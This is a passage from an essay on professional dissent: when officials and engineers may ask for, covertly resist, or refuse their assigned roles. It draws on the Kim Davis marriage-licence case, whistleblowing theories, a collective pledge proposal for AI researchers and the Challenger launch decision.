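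But being right to reject an instruction doesn't give an official her superior's powers. Applbaum's *Legitimacy in a Bastard Kingdom* discusses Edmund, the earl's illegitimate son in *King Lear*, who forges a letter to take the earldom from his half-brother. Edmund has a reasonable complaint about a custom that disinherits people because of their parents' conduct, but the forgery doesn't make him the rightful earl.

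The objection has almost no force against asking for a change, since the engineer who asks leaves the decision with the people who already had it and tells them something they need to know. It has more force against refusing, especially when nobody can overrule the refusal in time. The objection is weaker in a company than in government. The owners' authority comes from property and contracts, not from votes, and it is hard to see how property or a contract could entitle them to expose customers to a danger the customers don't know about. Still, the engineer agreed to work under that authority and can't simply transfer it to herself.

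### Guerrilla government

Some officials avoid the argument about authority by keeping their actions quiet. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, uses the term "guerrilla government" for the actions of public servants who work against their superiors' wishes, usually without going public. Typical methods include obeying in public and disobeying in private, stalling on a directive, and letting a superior's mistake go uncorrected. O'Leary first met the problem at 28, as a director at a state environmental agency, when her boss told her to fire her most creative employee, who had been leaking data and working secretly with environmental groups.

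Nextgov's *Leaders urged to manage dissent* (2006) discusses O'Leary's book *The Ethics of Dissent*, which is about employees who cannot freely voice disagreement and so act covertly instead of working openly for change. The article gives the example of Mark Felt, the FBI's second-highest official during the Watergate investigation, who secretly passed information to reporters. O'Leary's research suggests that employees also act covertly when they think speaking up would harm them more than acting in secret, or when they expect their resignation to damage the policy they care about. In Hirschman's terms, both voice and exit look useless to these employees. In the University of Kansas' *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017), O'Leary predicts that the more managers suppress professionals, the more of them will resist.

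The explanation is plausible, but it rests largely on case studies of people who were hiding what they did. Those cases can't show how common such resistance is or how much it would fall under better procedures. O'Leary also surveyed experienced managers, and 213 of the 216 who replied said that dissent is essential to a healthy organisation if managers handle it properly. That is encouraging, though few managers who dislike dissent would admit it to a researcher.

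Covert resistance is harder to justify than open refusal, even when it does the same immediate good. Suppose the engineer gains a week on every release by telling her manager that the developers are still working when they've already finished. Customers are safer, but the five-day rule now appears to work, so nobody has a reason to change it. Her successor, who doesn't know the trick, will get only five days. And if the developers already run half the tests, nobody can tell her, because nobody knows what she is worried about.

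Secrecy also makes it hard to distinguish principle from spite. O'Leary's cases range from officials who saved lives to officials who held up a permit because they were angry, and a colleague who saw only an unexplained delay could not tell which kind she was dealing with. Someone who refuses openly has to give reasons, and people with authority can overrule her, which answers much of the authority objection. Refusing openly may also give her some legal protection. *Guerrilla Statesmanship* describes an American case in which an appeals court sided with an employee named Dill, who had opposed his superiors' recommendations. The court held that he had spoken on a matter of public concern and hadn't stopped the police department or the district attorney's office from working properly.

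Openness isn't always required, however. Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania during the Second World War, secretly signed thousands of visas for Jewish refugees. If he had announced it, his government would probably have stopped him, and the refugees could not wait for a change of policy. O'Leary suggests that officials considering covert action should ask whether the harm is immediate and irreversible, whether they have tried the reasonable alternatives, and whether they are correct. Sugihara could be fairly confident that the harm was immediate and irreversible and that he was correct, but few people who quietly ignore a directive could be as confident of both.

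### Kim Davis

Kim Davis, by contrast, acted openly. In 2015 she was the elected clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky, and her office issued marriage licences. On 26 June the US Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry, and the state's governor, Steve Beshear, told the clerks to issue licences to them. *David Ermold v. Kim Davis* (White, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, recounts what followed. The county attorney told Davis that the law required her to comply. She objected on religious grounds but thought she shouldn't discriminate, so she stopped issuing licences to anyone until the state passed a law to accommodate her. On 6 July she turned away David Moore and David Ermold, told them she was acting under God's authority, and advised them to try another county.

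Other residents sued, and on 12 August the federal judge David Bunning ordered her to issue licences. He wrote that she was free to disagree with the Supreme Court but not excused from complying with its decision (quoted in Leonard, *Federal Court Rejects Recalcitrant County Clerk's Free Exercise Claim*). She still refused. On 3 September Bunning clarified in an *Order* (2015) that the injunction covered everyone legally eligible to marry in Kentucky, and the same day he found her in contempt and jailed her. She spent five days in jail, according to CNN's *Ex-Kentucky official Kim Davis, who denied same-sex marriage licenses, owes over $360,000* (2024). Meanwhile her deputies issued licences, including one to Moore and Ermold.

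That December a new governor, Matt Bevin, ordered that the clerks' names be removed from the form. The legislature then had to decide on a permanent form. Equality Federation's *KY Senate Unanimously Approves One Marriage License Form* (2016) reports that the state senate first approved separate forms for gay and straight couples and rejected a single form by 23 votes to 15. Weeks later it approved a single form unanimously. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to marriage licenses* (2016) removed the clerk's name and signature and let each partner appear as "bride", "groom" or "spouse". Clerks still have to provide the form, check that the applicants have filled it in, and deliver the licence. Davis accepted this and asked the appeals court to dismiss her appeals as moot, which it did.

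The 2016 law was a good change to the clerk's role. It removed the part of the job that Davis could not accept, and it also benefits later clerks with the same objection. Couples lost nothing by it, whereas separate forms would have marked some marriages as different to spare the clerks.

Moore and Ermold's own lawsuit, for damages, continued for years after the law had changed. A jury awarded them 50,000 dollars each in 2023, and the appeals court upheld the award in March 2025. On 10 November 2025 the Supreme Court refused, without giving a reason, to hear Davis's appeal (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court declines to hear case on constitutionality of same-sex marriage*), which settled her liability. She had already lost her office in the 2018 election.

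A year later, the couple were still trying to collect the debt, which had grown to $565,285.91 with legal fees and costs. Snyder reports in *Federal judge orders Kim Davis to explain why she didn't disclose inheritance* that in November 2026 a magistrate judge declined to hold Davis in contempt over undisclosed property transfers but ordered her to explain herself. According to Instinct Magazine's *Remember Kim Davis?*, she replied that she had never meant to hide anything. The judge had not yet decided on sanctions, and a state lawsuit over the transfers was still under way.

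Davis's lawyers, Staver, Mihet and colleagues (2025), point out in *Reply in Support of Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that she tried to change the rule before she broke it. While *Obergefell* was pending, she asked legislators to take clerks' names off the licences, and she also petitioned the governor. She paused licences for every couple, gay or straight. Beshear refused the accommodation, but accepted licences with her name crossed out once she was in jail. The legislature later gave her what she had asked for, with no votes against. The lawyers also say that Beshear had no authority to change the form, since the statute still referred to one man and one woman. Justice Clarence Thomas, commenting on an earlier appeal in 2020, wrote that *Obergefell* had left her with a choice between her religious beliefs and her job. On this account, the state could have prevented the conflict by acting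 on her request sooner.

The couple's lawyers reply in *Brief in Opposition* (Gartland, Buckles and colleagues, 2025) that she knew what the law required, since she had read the decision and both the governor and the county attorney had told her what it meant. They quote an appeals judge, John Bush, who wrote that she was not entitled to "self-create an accommodation" when the state had not offered one. Moore objected to being sent elsewhere, saying at the trial that nobody tells people to go to another county to pay their property taxes.

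A third appeals judge, Chad Readler, agreed that Davis was liable but did not want to rule out religious defences for officials in other circumstances. In his view, it counted against her that she had used the authority of the whole office, making every employee follow her policy, instead of seeking an exemption only for herself. This seems the decisive point. Petitioning the legislators took no power from anyone, but by closing the licence desk she decided for everyone in Rowan County whether they could get a marriage licence there. Her defenders can fairly answer that stepping aside would not have solved her problem, because the form carried her name even when a deputy issued it. But she could have kept petitioning while her deputies issued licences, or resigned. Instead, she made couples who had no part in designing the form wait for it to change.

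### The symmetry objection

The release engineer who challenged her deadline and Davis both believed that their jobs made them act badly, and both tried to change this, though people who admire the engineer may think Davis was simply wrong. The *symmetry objection* is that any theory that permits dissent we admire also permits dissent we reject. White makes a version of it in the Davis opinion, arguing that if conscience excuses a clerk from serving same-sex couples, it also excuses a clerk who thinks interracial marriage sinful, an election official who won't count women's votes, and a zoning official who dislikes Christianity and blocks a church.

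Many people will be convinced by the reply that the engineer is right and Davis was not, but Davis's supporters will say the reverse, and a theory of what officials may do has to work while they disagree. A better reply appeals to the purpose of the role. The engineer complains that her deadline stops her doing what release engineers are for. A clerk's office exists to issue licences to people entitled to them, and Davis's objection came from her religion, not from that purpose. This difference gives the engineer a reason to act *as an engineer* that Davis lacked as a clerk. But people also dispute purposes, and Davis could say that Kentucky had created her office to license marriage as its own statutes then defined it.

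The other reply is to accept the symmetry for some routes but not for others. Anyone may ask for a role to change, whatever their beliefs, because those with authority can refuse. So a theory that supports the engineer's request also, rightly, supports Davis's letters to legislators. Blocking a service that other people are entitled to is different, and we can judge it fairly by imagining an official with the opposite convictions doing the same thing.

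In a real example from 2004, San Francisco's mayor, Gavin Newsom, had city officials issue marriage licences to same-sex couples although California law forbade it. The state's supreme court stopped him within weeks and later declared about 4,000 marriages void, because a local official could not set aside a statute because he believed it was unconstitutional. Many people will judge Newsom and Davis differently because he gave people something the law denied them, while she withheld something it guaranteed. But someone who condemns Davis *only* for putting her own judgement above the law has to condemn Newsom too.

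Dianne Hensley, a justice of the peace in Texas, took a more limited course. She declined to conduct same-sex weddings herself and referred couples to other officiants. In 2019 the state's judicial conduct commission gave her a public warning because it said this cast doubt on her impartiality. She sued. In October 2025 the state's highest court amended the code of conduct to let judges decline weddings for religious reasons, according to LifeSiteNews' *Judge penalized for refusing to conduct homosexual ‘marriages’ wins $640k*, an account sympathetic to Hensley. KXXV's *McLennan County judge wins $640,000 judgment after refusing to perform same-sex marriages* reports that a trial court then ordered the commission to pay her $640,000, all but $10,000 of it for legal fees and other expenses.

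The commission's worry was reasonable, since a gay man with a case in Hensley's court might well wonder how she would treat him. But she only declined to take part herself, the couples could still marry nearby, and a body with authority over her role eventually changed its rules. Someone who finds her convictions objectionable might accept the same conduct from a prison doctor who won't attend executions and lets a colleague go instead.

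A rule that judges dissent by its route rather than its content would have stopped Davis from closing her office, but it would also have stopped Sugihara from issuing his visas. Allowing an exception for grave and irreversible harm seems better than condemning him. Others will claim that exception in bad cases, so the symmetry objection still applies, but only to the few people who can plausibly say that lives depend on their disobedience. The release engineer doesn't need the exception to ask for fifteen days. A colleague who thinks five days of testing is already too many can ask for three, and neither request changes what customers receive until somebody with authority over the calendar has considered it.

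## When the duty applies and how much it demands

The release engineer could probably improve a dozen things about her company with a well-timed email, but nobody thinks she has a duty to improve them all. A reason to change something becomes a duty when somebody could fairly complain that she ignored it. A customer who loses money because of an untested fault can certainly complain about the company's deadline, but whether he can also complain about her silence depends on several other facts.

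### When silence is a failing

The duty applies only if the harm is serious enough. If the missing tests only check the spelling in the help pages, the customer has little to complain about. What she should do also depends on whether the problem recurs. If the company rushes out a single version for Christmas, a new calendar in the spring would come too late for that version, so she should consider refusing to sign if the danger is grave. If the deadline is permanent, she has more reason to get the rule itself changed.

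The problem also has to be close to her own work, as an untested release is for the person who signs it. An accountant who hears about the tests over lunch has some reason to mention them, but hardly anyone would say he had failed at his job if he forgot. She needs some power to affect the matter too, but it is enough if she can reach the people who set the calendar and knows something they don't.

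Someone else may be better placed to act. If the head of testing knows about the missing days and has a say over the calendar, he has the stronger duty. But that excuses the engineer only if he is doing something about the problem, which she can find out by asking him. In a large company, everyone can easily assume that someone more senior is dealing with it.

What professionals stand to lose limits how much they must do, as it does under Rawls's duty to help establish just arrangements. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how the risk to an employee can grow. She objects to a task, and her employer tells her to get on with it. Many people give in at this point, which the primer regards as an entirely reasonable choice for an individual. If she objects again, the employer may threaten to dismiss her, and someone with a mortgage or a family may be unable to hold out. An engineer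 with savings and a job offer elsewhere should therefore be readier to object again than a colleague in the same post who has neither.

None of these conditions has a fixed threshold. A one-in-fifty chance of success is more than enough if asking takes five minutes and somebody might otherwise die, but far too low if asking will probably end the professional's career and the worst likely result of silence is a few annoyed customers.

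### De George's tests

Philosophers have worked out conditions of this kind most fully for whistleblowing. In the usual case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, an insider goes outside the chain of command and discloses non-public information about illegal or immoral conduct to stop it. Tyler Shultz did this in 2015, when he told a state regulator about deception at his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos. Many business ethicists think such disclosure needs justification because employees owe their firm some loyalty. Others reply that a job is only an exchange of money for labour.

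The business ethicist Richard De George proposed five tests, which The Ethics Centre describes as the standard framework in the field. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* presents them to engineers roughly as follows:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do the public serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told her immediate superior about the threat and concluded that he will do nothing effective.
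3. She has tried the other internal procedures, or as many as the danger to others and to herself makes reasonable.
4. She has evidence strong enough to persuade an impartial outsider.
5. She has good reason to think that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

LLRX's *Why Don't More People Support Whistleblowers?* explains that disclosure is permissible if it meets the first three tests but obligatory only if it meets all five. So an employee who expects to fail, or to suffer badly, may still go public but doesn't have to. This follows from the general rule that people need not make huge sacrifices for others. Theranos's lawyers hounded Shultz and his family, costing the family hundreds of thousands of dollars. Because whistleblowers also risk demotion, bullying and even prison, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) grants that one might hesitate to call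 whistleblowing a duty at all.

The test about evidence seems to be in the wrong place. The tests permit an employee to publicly accuse her company of endangering people even when she has nothing that would persuade an outsider. If she is wrong, her colleagues may lose their jobs for no reason. It would be more sensible to require good evidence before anyone goes public. Whether she has a duty to do so would then depend on how likely she is to succeed and how much she would have to sacrifice.

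### Davis and complicity

Michael Davis (1996) argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that the standard theory conflicts with the facts about whistleblowers. In *On complicity theory*, Kline (2006) lists the three difficulties Davis raises as burden, missing harm and failure. The standard theory treats obligatory disclosure as a fairly modest act of help, but whistleblowers often suffer badly for it. Some reveal wrongdoing that does no obvious harm, and others reveal a harm but fail to prevent it.

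Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, who testified to the commission investigating the 1986 loss of Challenger. The crew were already dead, so his testimony could not save them. Davis thinks that saying it prevented the harm of a false official record stretches "harm" until it means little more than "wrong".

Davis instead bases the duty on the employee's own involvement. An employee has to disclose what she knows if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she goes public. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis's observation that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". As Jing points out in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, complicity is wrong in itself on this view. An employee may therefore have to speak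 even if she will prevent nothing.

Davis's account explains why the release engineer seems to have a stronger duty than the accountant, even if both could report the same danger with the same evidence. She signs the releases, a difference that De George's tests leave out. But Davis's account is too narrow in other cases. It covers only current insiders, so it leaves out people such as Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. And if the accountant learned that Friday's release would kill someone, he would surely have to speak, however little his own work contributed to it.

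Kline thinks the three difficulties rest on misunderstandings of the standard theory or misreadings of the cases. Kline also objects that Davis can't explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even when disclosure may ruin a company's reputation and put some of its staff out of work. This is a good point, since the public presumably wants to be safe and cares little about employees' consciences. But the public's reason for protecting whistleblowers need not be the employee's reason for speaking. She may owe it to the customers not to help endanger them, and the public may protect her because it benefits from what she discloses.

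### Why asking needs less justification

Both theories concern going public, which is a much more drastic step than asking a manager for ten more days. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, offers a useful method for moving from the first case to the second. She identifies what is presumptively wrong with leaking classified information and derives from it the conditions a leaker should meet. A leaker crosses a boundary around state secrets, so the information should be something the public ought to know. The leaker should also try lawful means first, unless they would be useless, and take serious precautions against harm.

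An engineer who asks her manager for more time breaks no confidence and overrides nobody's decision, so she has much less to justify than a whistleblower does. MacDougall (2015), in *Whistleblowing*, also insists on distinguishing internal reporting from whistleblowing. De George's requirements to tell a superior and try internal procedures can't be preconditions for her request, because she meets them by making it. The harm can also be smaller than whistleblowing requires, since a moderate risk that returns with every release is reason enough for a conversation.

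She also needs less evidence. A reasonable suspicion is enough, particularly as asking about it may settle the matter, but she should be honest about how sure she is. She doesn't need to think she will probably succeed, only that the attempt isn't hopeless.

The limit on how much a professional must sacrifice should stay the same. In most offices a polite request carries little risk, but some managers dismiss people for asking, and under them an internal request can be as dangerous as a leak. The requirement that the duty relate to her own work should, if anything, become stricter, because a duty to request every worthwhile change in everybody's job would leave her no time to do her own.

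She also does not have to keep asking forever. If her manager hears her out and gives a serious reason for keeping the deadline, asking again a week later adds nothing. She should try again if a fault gets through that the missing tests would have caught, or if a new manager arrives.

### The release engineer's numbers

Some invented numbers help to compare her options. Suppose the company rushes ten releases a year, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a harm of 1,000 units. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the size, which is 20 units a release. If full testing halves the chance, it saves 10 units a release, so a longer deadline is worth 100 units a year. Over the first year, her options are worth:

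- Asking alone, with a 15 per cent chance of winning the change: 0.15 × 100 = 15 units.
- Refusing to sign one release, with a 30 per cent chance that the refusal holds: 0.30 × 10 = 3 units.
- Asking with colleagues, who raise the chance of winning the change to 60 per cent: 0.60 × 100 = 60 units.

Asking alone is worth five times as much as refusing once. The refusal is twice as likely to succeed, but it covers only one release, while a new deadline covers ten. With two releases a year the options would be equal, and with one she would do better to refuse. If the new deadline lasted five years, asking alone would be worth 75 units. Asking with colleagues quadruples the value of the request.

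If she could refuse all ten releases with the same chance of success each time, her refusals would be worth 30 units, twice as much as asking alone. She probably couldn't, because the company would give the job to someone else after the first or second refusal. A single refusal might also make her managers reconsider the deadline. If the chance of that were 12 per cent, refusing once would be worth as much as asking alone.

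The most important omission is the harm done by delay. If each release also repairs security faults, waiting ten more days leaves customers exposed for longer. If that harm came to 10 units a release, the longer deadline would gain nothing, and she ought to ask for faster tests instead.

A non-consequentialist, who thinks right and wrong depend on more than total benefit and harm, could accept every figure and still not treat the result as decisive. The customers who receive Friday's version may have a claim to tested software. She can't answer them by saying she signed it to keep her manager's goodwill for a request that will help other people. Refusing may also be wrong, even where it scores best, if the deadline legitimately binds her. On Davis's view, having no chance of success wouldn't free her from complicity.

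The totals also don't show how much of her own career she must risk for 15 units of other people's safety. They are more useful for choosing between options that are clearly permissible. On these figures, she should talk to her colleagues before her manager.

### What people could do and what they will do

The 15 per cent is a forecast of how her managers will respond. They could agree, since nobody is stopping them. She has to decide whether to plan on what they could do or on what they will do, and philosophers debate a similar question about a person's own future choices. Holly Smith introduced the standard example in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) made it famous.

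In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student wants Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never reviews it, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would freely choose not to do it.

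*Possibilists* hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. *Actualists* hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. If the professor agrees, as possibilists recommend, the student ends up without a job, but actualism seems to let the professor escape a duty through her own laziness.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they distinguish evaluating options from choosing which set of options to compare. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as saying that the right set depends on the question. If the question is whether to agree, the professor should compare agreeing with declining, and decline. If the question is whether to agree *and do the review*, doing both is better than anything else she could do. So she ought to agree and do the review, yet she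 ought not to agree. This sounds contradictory, because someone who ought to do two things together normally ought to do each of them. But it allows someone to advise her to decline and still criticise her for being the kind of person who has to decline.

Both sides can treat the managers' choices as part of the engineer's circumstances, since she doesn't make them. She should plan around what the managers will probably do, while still thinking that they ought to do better. Suppose that if the company moved the deadline to day fifteen, the developers would use up the extra ten days and leave her with five, as before. Then she should instead ask for the authority to hold back an untested release. She should also be a little suspicious of her forecasts, because "they would never agree" is a convenient thing to believe, and she can usually test it by asking.

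The dispute applies more directly to what an engineer will do herself. She might take the job because she plans to change the deadline from inside. If she would instead get used to the deadline, as Gioia got used to his worries at Ford, an actualist will say that her plan is no reason to take the job. A possibilist will say that she should take the job and carry out the plan, because she could. She can make the disagreement matter less by making herself more likely to follow through, for example by telling a friend that she will bring up the deadline by March and asking him to check.

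### "Someone worse would replace me"

An engineer considering refusing or resigning may expect the company to replace her with someone who cares less. She may be right, and if so, the calculation should include this. Suppose a careless successor would raise the chance of harm from 2 to 2.5 per cent. That adds 5 units of expected harm a release, or 50 a year. If asking for a longer deadline carried a 10 per cent risk of dismissal, that risk would add 5 units of expected harm to customers, and asking alone would still have a net benefit of 10 units. At a 30 per cent risk, the net benefit would be zero.

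This gives her a reason to keep the job, but rarely a good reason to keep quiet in it. Staying makes customers safer only if she does more than sign what her successor would sign, for example by choosing better tests or asking for more time.

The argument is also suspiciously easy to make. Sanson could have said that the next executioner of Paris would be clumsier. If five engineers each believe that the other four are more careless, at least four of them are wrong. Even when the belief is true, someone who accepts Davis's view would still hold the engineer who stays and signs responsible for her own wrong, just as a worse successor would be responsible for hers.

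### Moving first

Asking with colleagues was the best option in the calculation, but the first person to speak takes most of the risk. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined what had discouraged whistleblowers. Fear of retaliation was a factor in 13 of the 30 cases, social costs in 14, and doubt that anyone would act in 12. The evidence was unclear in many of the others. All 30 people spoke up, so the study can't show how often such fears keep people silent.

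Protecting the first person to speak up may not lead her colleagues to support her. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) mathematically models a whistleblower in Britain's health service and the colleagues who decide whether to support her. The colleagues may be implicated in the wrongdoing themselves, and managers have power over their careers. In the model, protecting the whistleblower's job has no effect on whether her colleagues support her, because it does not reduce their own risk. A promise not to dismiss the release engineer, for example, would not protect colleagues who have also signed rushed releases.

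Companies can face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all cooperated.

The engineers' problem may be easier than that. Each of them might ask for a longer deadline if assured that enough of the others would too. Sociologists use the term "critical mass" for the minimum number of people or amount of money that collective action needs. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) traces the idea to Marwell and Oliver.

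A conditional promise can assure professionals that others will join them. If each of five engineers waits until three others have spoken, nobody ever speaks. But each could sign a note promising to join a request for fifteen days if at least four of them sign. Once four have signed, the signers ask together, so nobody has to go first.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge of this kind for researchers who worry about advanced AI but may feel powerless to change its course alone. Each would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed too. The proposal leaves both numbers open and names seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would check where signers work and publish a running count for each company, without naming the company. It would keep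 signers' names secret until enough people had signed. Signers could then take leave or do only safety research at work.

The pledge differs from both an open letter and a resignation. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement doesn't call for a pause. A signer can therefore keep working as before. Someone who resigns and urges others to follow, as one researcher did according to Fortune (2026), gives up the job whether or not anyone follows, while someone who signs the pledge makes most of the sacrifice only if many others do too.

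The pledge would not remove the risk, though. According to the proposal itself, there is probably no completely safe way to verify a work email address, so an employer might discover who had signed. If the pledge took effect, signers could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

Nothing would force researchers who signed to keep the promise either. A researcher who would prefer everyone else to stop while she carried on would still prefer that when the time came to stop. Requiring enough signatures at every company reassures researchers that their rivals will stop too, but then too few signatures at one company would block the whole plan.

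One commenter on the proposal suggests that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers. The proposal's author replies that the labs still need their researchers, but agrees that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer. The author also thinks a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. That is optimistic, since a low count might equally mean that researchers were afraid of being identified or weren't very worried.

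A credible pledge would still change what people can say in their own defence. Without one, a worried researcher can truthfully say that she would lose a lot by acting alone and achieve very little. That is a good reason not to walk out by herself, but a weaker reason not to sign a pledge that binds her only if enough others sign too. She may have other reasons not to sign, such as believing that the work does more good than harm or being unable to afford K months without pay. The release engineer has fewer excuses, because she needs only three more signatures and can easily ask for them in person.

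## People who approve releases

Before the release engineer and her colleagues ask for more time, they should work out what her signature is for. When she signs, she tells people that the version is fit to use, makes the final decision on whether customers get it, and starts the release. In many organisations different people do these three jobs, and each job has its own ideal duties.

### Carrying out, certifying and deciding

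Someone who *carries out* a release copies the software to the servers or starts the engines. She should do this correctly, check that the right people have approved the release, and stop if something is plainly wrong. Nobody expects her to repeat the tests.

Someone who certifies a product states that it meets a standard. She should state only what the evidence supports, even if the company loses a sale. On the filtering model, her role requires her to disregard promised dates and bonuses, because readers would learn very little about the product from a certificate influenced by them.

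Someone who decides on a release has to weigh factors that the certifier leaves out. She may reasonably release a version that fails the standard if, for example, it fixes a security hole that thieves are already using. But she should get honest evidence first, explain her decision and take responsibility for the result. She shouldn't persuade the certifier to change the certificate so that there seems to be nothing left to decide.

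The release engineer's company has in effect already decided to release on day five, yet it still asks her for something that looks like a certificate. She could propose that on day five she sign a statement of which tests have and haven't run, and that a manager sign the release. This would relieve her of most of the conflict without moving the deadline, but customers would be safer only if the manager sometimes refused to sign.

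*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers criteria for judging whether an organisation has assigned someone a suitable responsibility. The responsibility should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. One example, very close to her case, is that nobody should give an engineer the task of delivering on time if that conflicts with a moral and legal duty to make the product acceptably safe. The criteria apply to whoever assigns the work, so she would make a better case in a meeting by citing them than by complaining about being rushed.

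### What the professional codes require

The engineering codes deal mostly with certifying. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, requires engineers to put public safety first and approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. If somebody overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. IEEE, an international association of electrical and electronics engineers, also commits its members to promptly disclosing anything that might endanger the public.

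The software engineering code that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and IEEE's Computer Society adopted in the late 1990s best fits the release engineer's case. It permits engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specification and has passed appropriate tests. She can hardly have that belief about a version that missed ten days of testing. The code also forbids managers to ask a software engineer for anything inconsistent with it, so whoever set the calendar has a duty too.

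Under ACM's 2018 code, people who can't reliably predict a system's future risks should reassess those risks often while it is in use, or not deploy it. The code also calls for members to challenge rules they judge unethical, which comes close to a duty to contest a role.

A code of ethics can't stop a release, though. ACM can expel a member, but her employer can dismiss her, and many people who approve software belong to neither association. She can still use a code to show her manager that the standard isn't just her own. That will help most if she does it well before a release is due.

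### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, a group of managers confused certifying with deciding, and seven people died after the space shuttle Challenger launched the next morning. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, and NASA required its contractors to certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) on the morning of the launch, and Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept burning gas inside the boosters' joints. The certificate Thiokol had signed on 9 January did not mention any O-ring problem.

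The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed the evening from testimony. At 8.45 the engineers began a teleconference with NASA managers in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, whose later testimony Davis uses as a test case, had inspected the boosters from that flight and found far more soot past the seals than on a warm flight. But he couldn't put a number on the risk, and some soot had also got past the seals at 75 degrees.

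George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He may also have asked whether he should wait until April to launch. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol manager who signed flight-readiness documents, then asked for five minutes off the line to confer.

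Thiokol took about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch. Kilminster read their reasons to NASA. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

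Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, Thiokol's people found themselves trying to prove to NASA that the booster would *not* work, and they couldn't. This reversal of the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. If nobody knows whether the seals will hold, requiring proof of danger allows a launch that the normal rule would have stopped. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concerns, which counted against him only because the engineers were expected to prove the launch was unsafe.

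Much the same thing happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal, and the commission agreed that Rockwell's recommendation was ambiguous. A certifier who wants to stop a release should probably say "no" explicitly.

Managers are entitled to decide, and Boisjoly told the commission that he would never take that right away from them. Mason's remark about hats is famous as an example of managers silencing engineers, but the trouble was that NASA was relying on Thiokol to certify the flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed* reported that NASA policy would have required a postponement if Thiokol had refused to recommend the flight. When Lund switched from his engineering role to his management role, Thiokol sent NASA a management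 decision presented as a certification, so no one was certifying the flight.

Allan McDonald, who directed the booster project for Thiokol, was at the launch site in Florida. He told The Commercial Dispatch that he was responsible for signing the recommendation to launch, that he refused, and that his boss, Joe Kilminster, signed it in Utah. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that such a request would have been unusual because Kilminster signed all such documents. Nobody disputes that Kilminster signed and faxed the recommendation that night. McDonald kept arguing for a delay. NASA's managers told him that the launch was not his concern, but that they would pass on his points as advice. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing everyone on board.

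### Why refusing to sign changed so little

McDonald was surely right not to sign, and he knew that he was risking his career. But NASA only needed a signature from Thiokol, so someone else there could sign when he refused. The people with the final say also never heard about his refusal. The launch director, Gene Thomas, and the two most senior shuttle managers all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if the launch rules had included a 53-degree limit, so a written limit would have stopped the launch even though McDonald's refusal did not.

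Mulloy had a point when he complained about the timing, since the night before a launch is a poor time to write a rule. But NASA had already imposed a formal constraint on launches in 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight. Mulloy himself then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger, and the managers above him did not know it existed. An engineer who wins a new rule should therefore also ask who can waive it and who will hear about the waiver.

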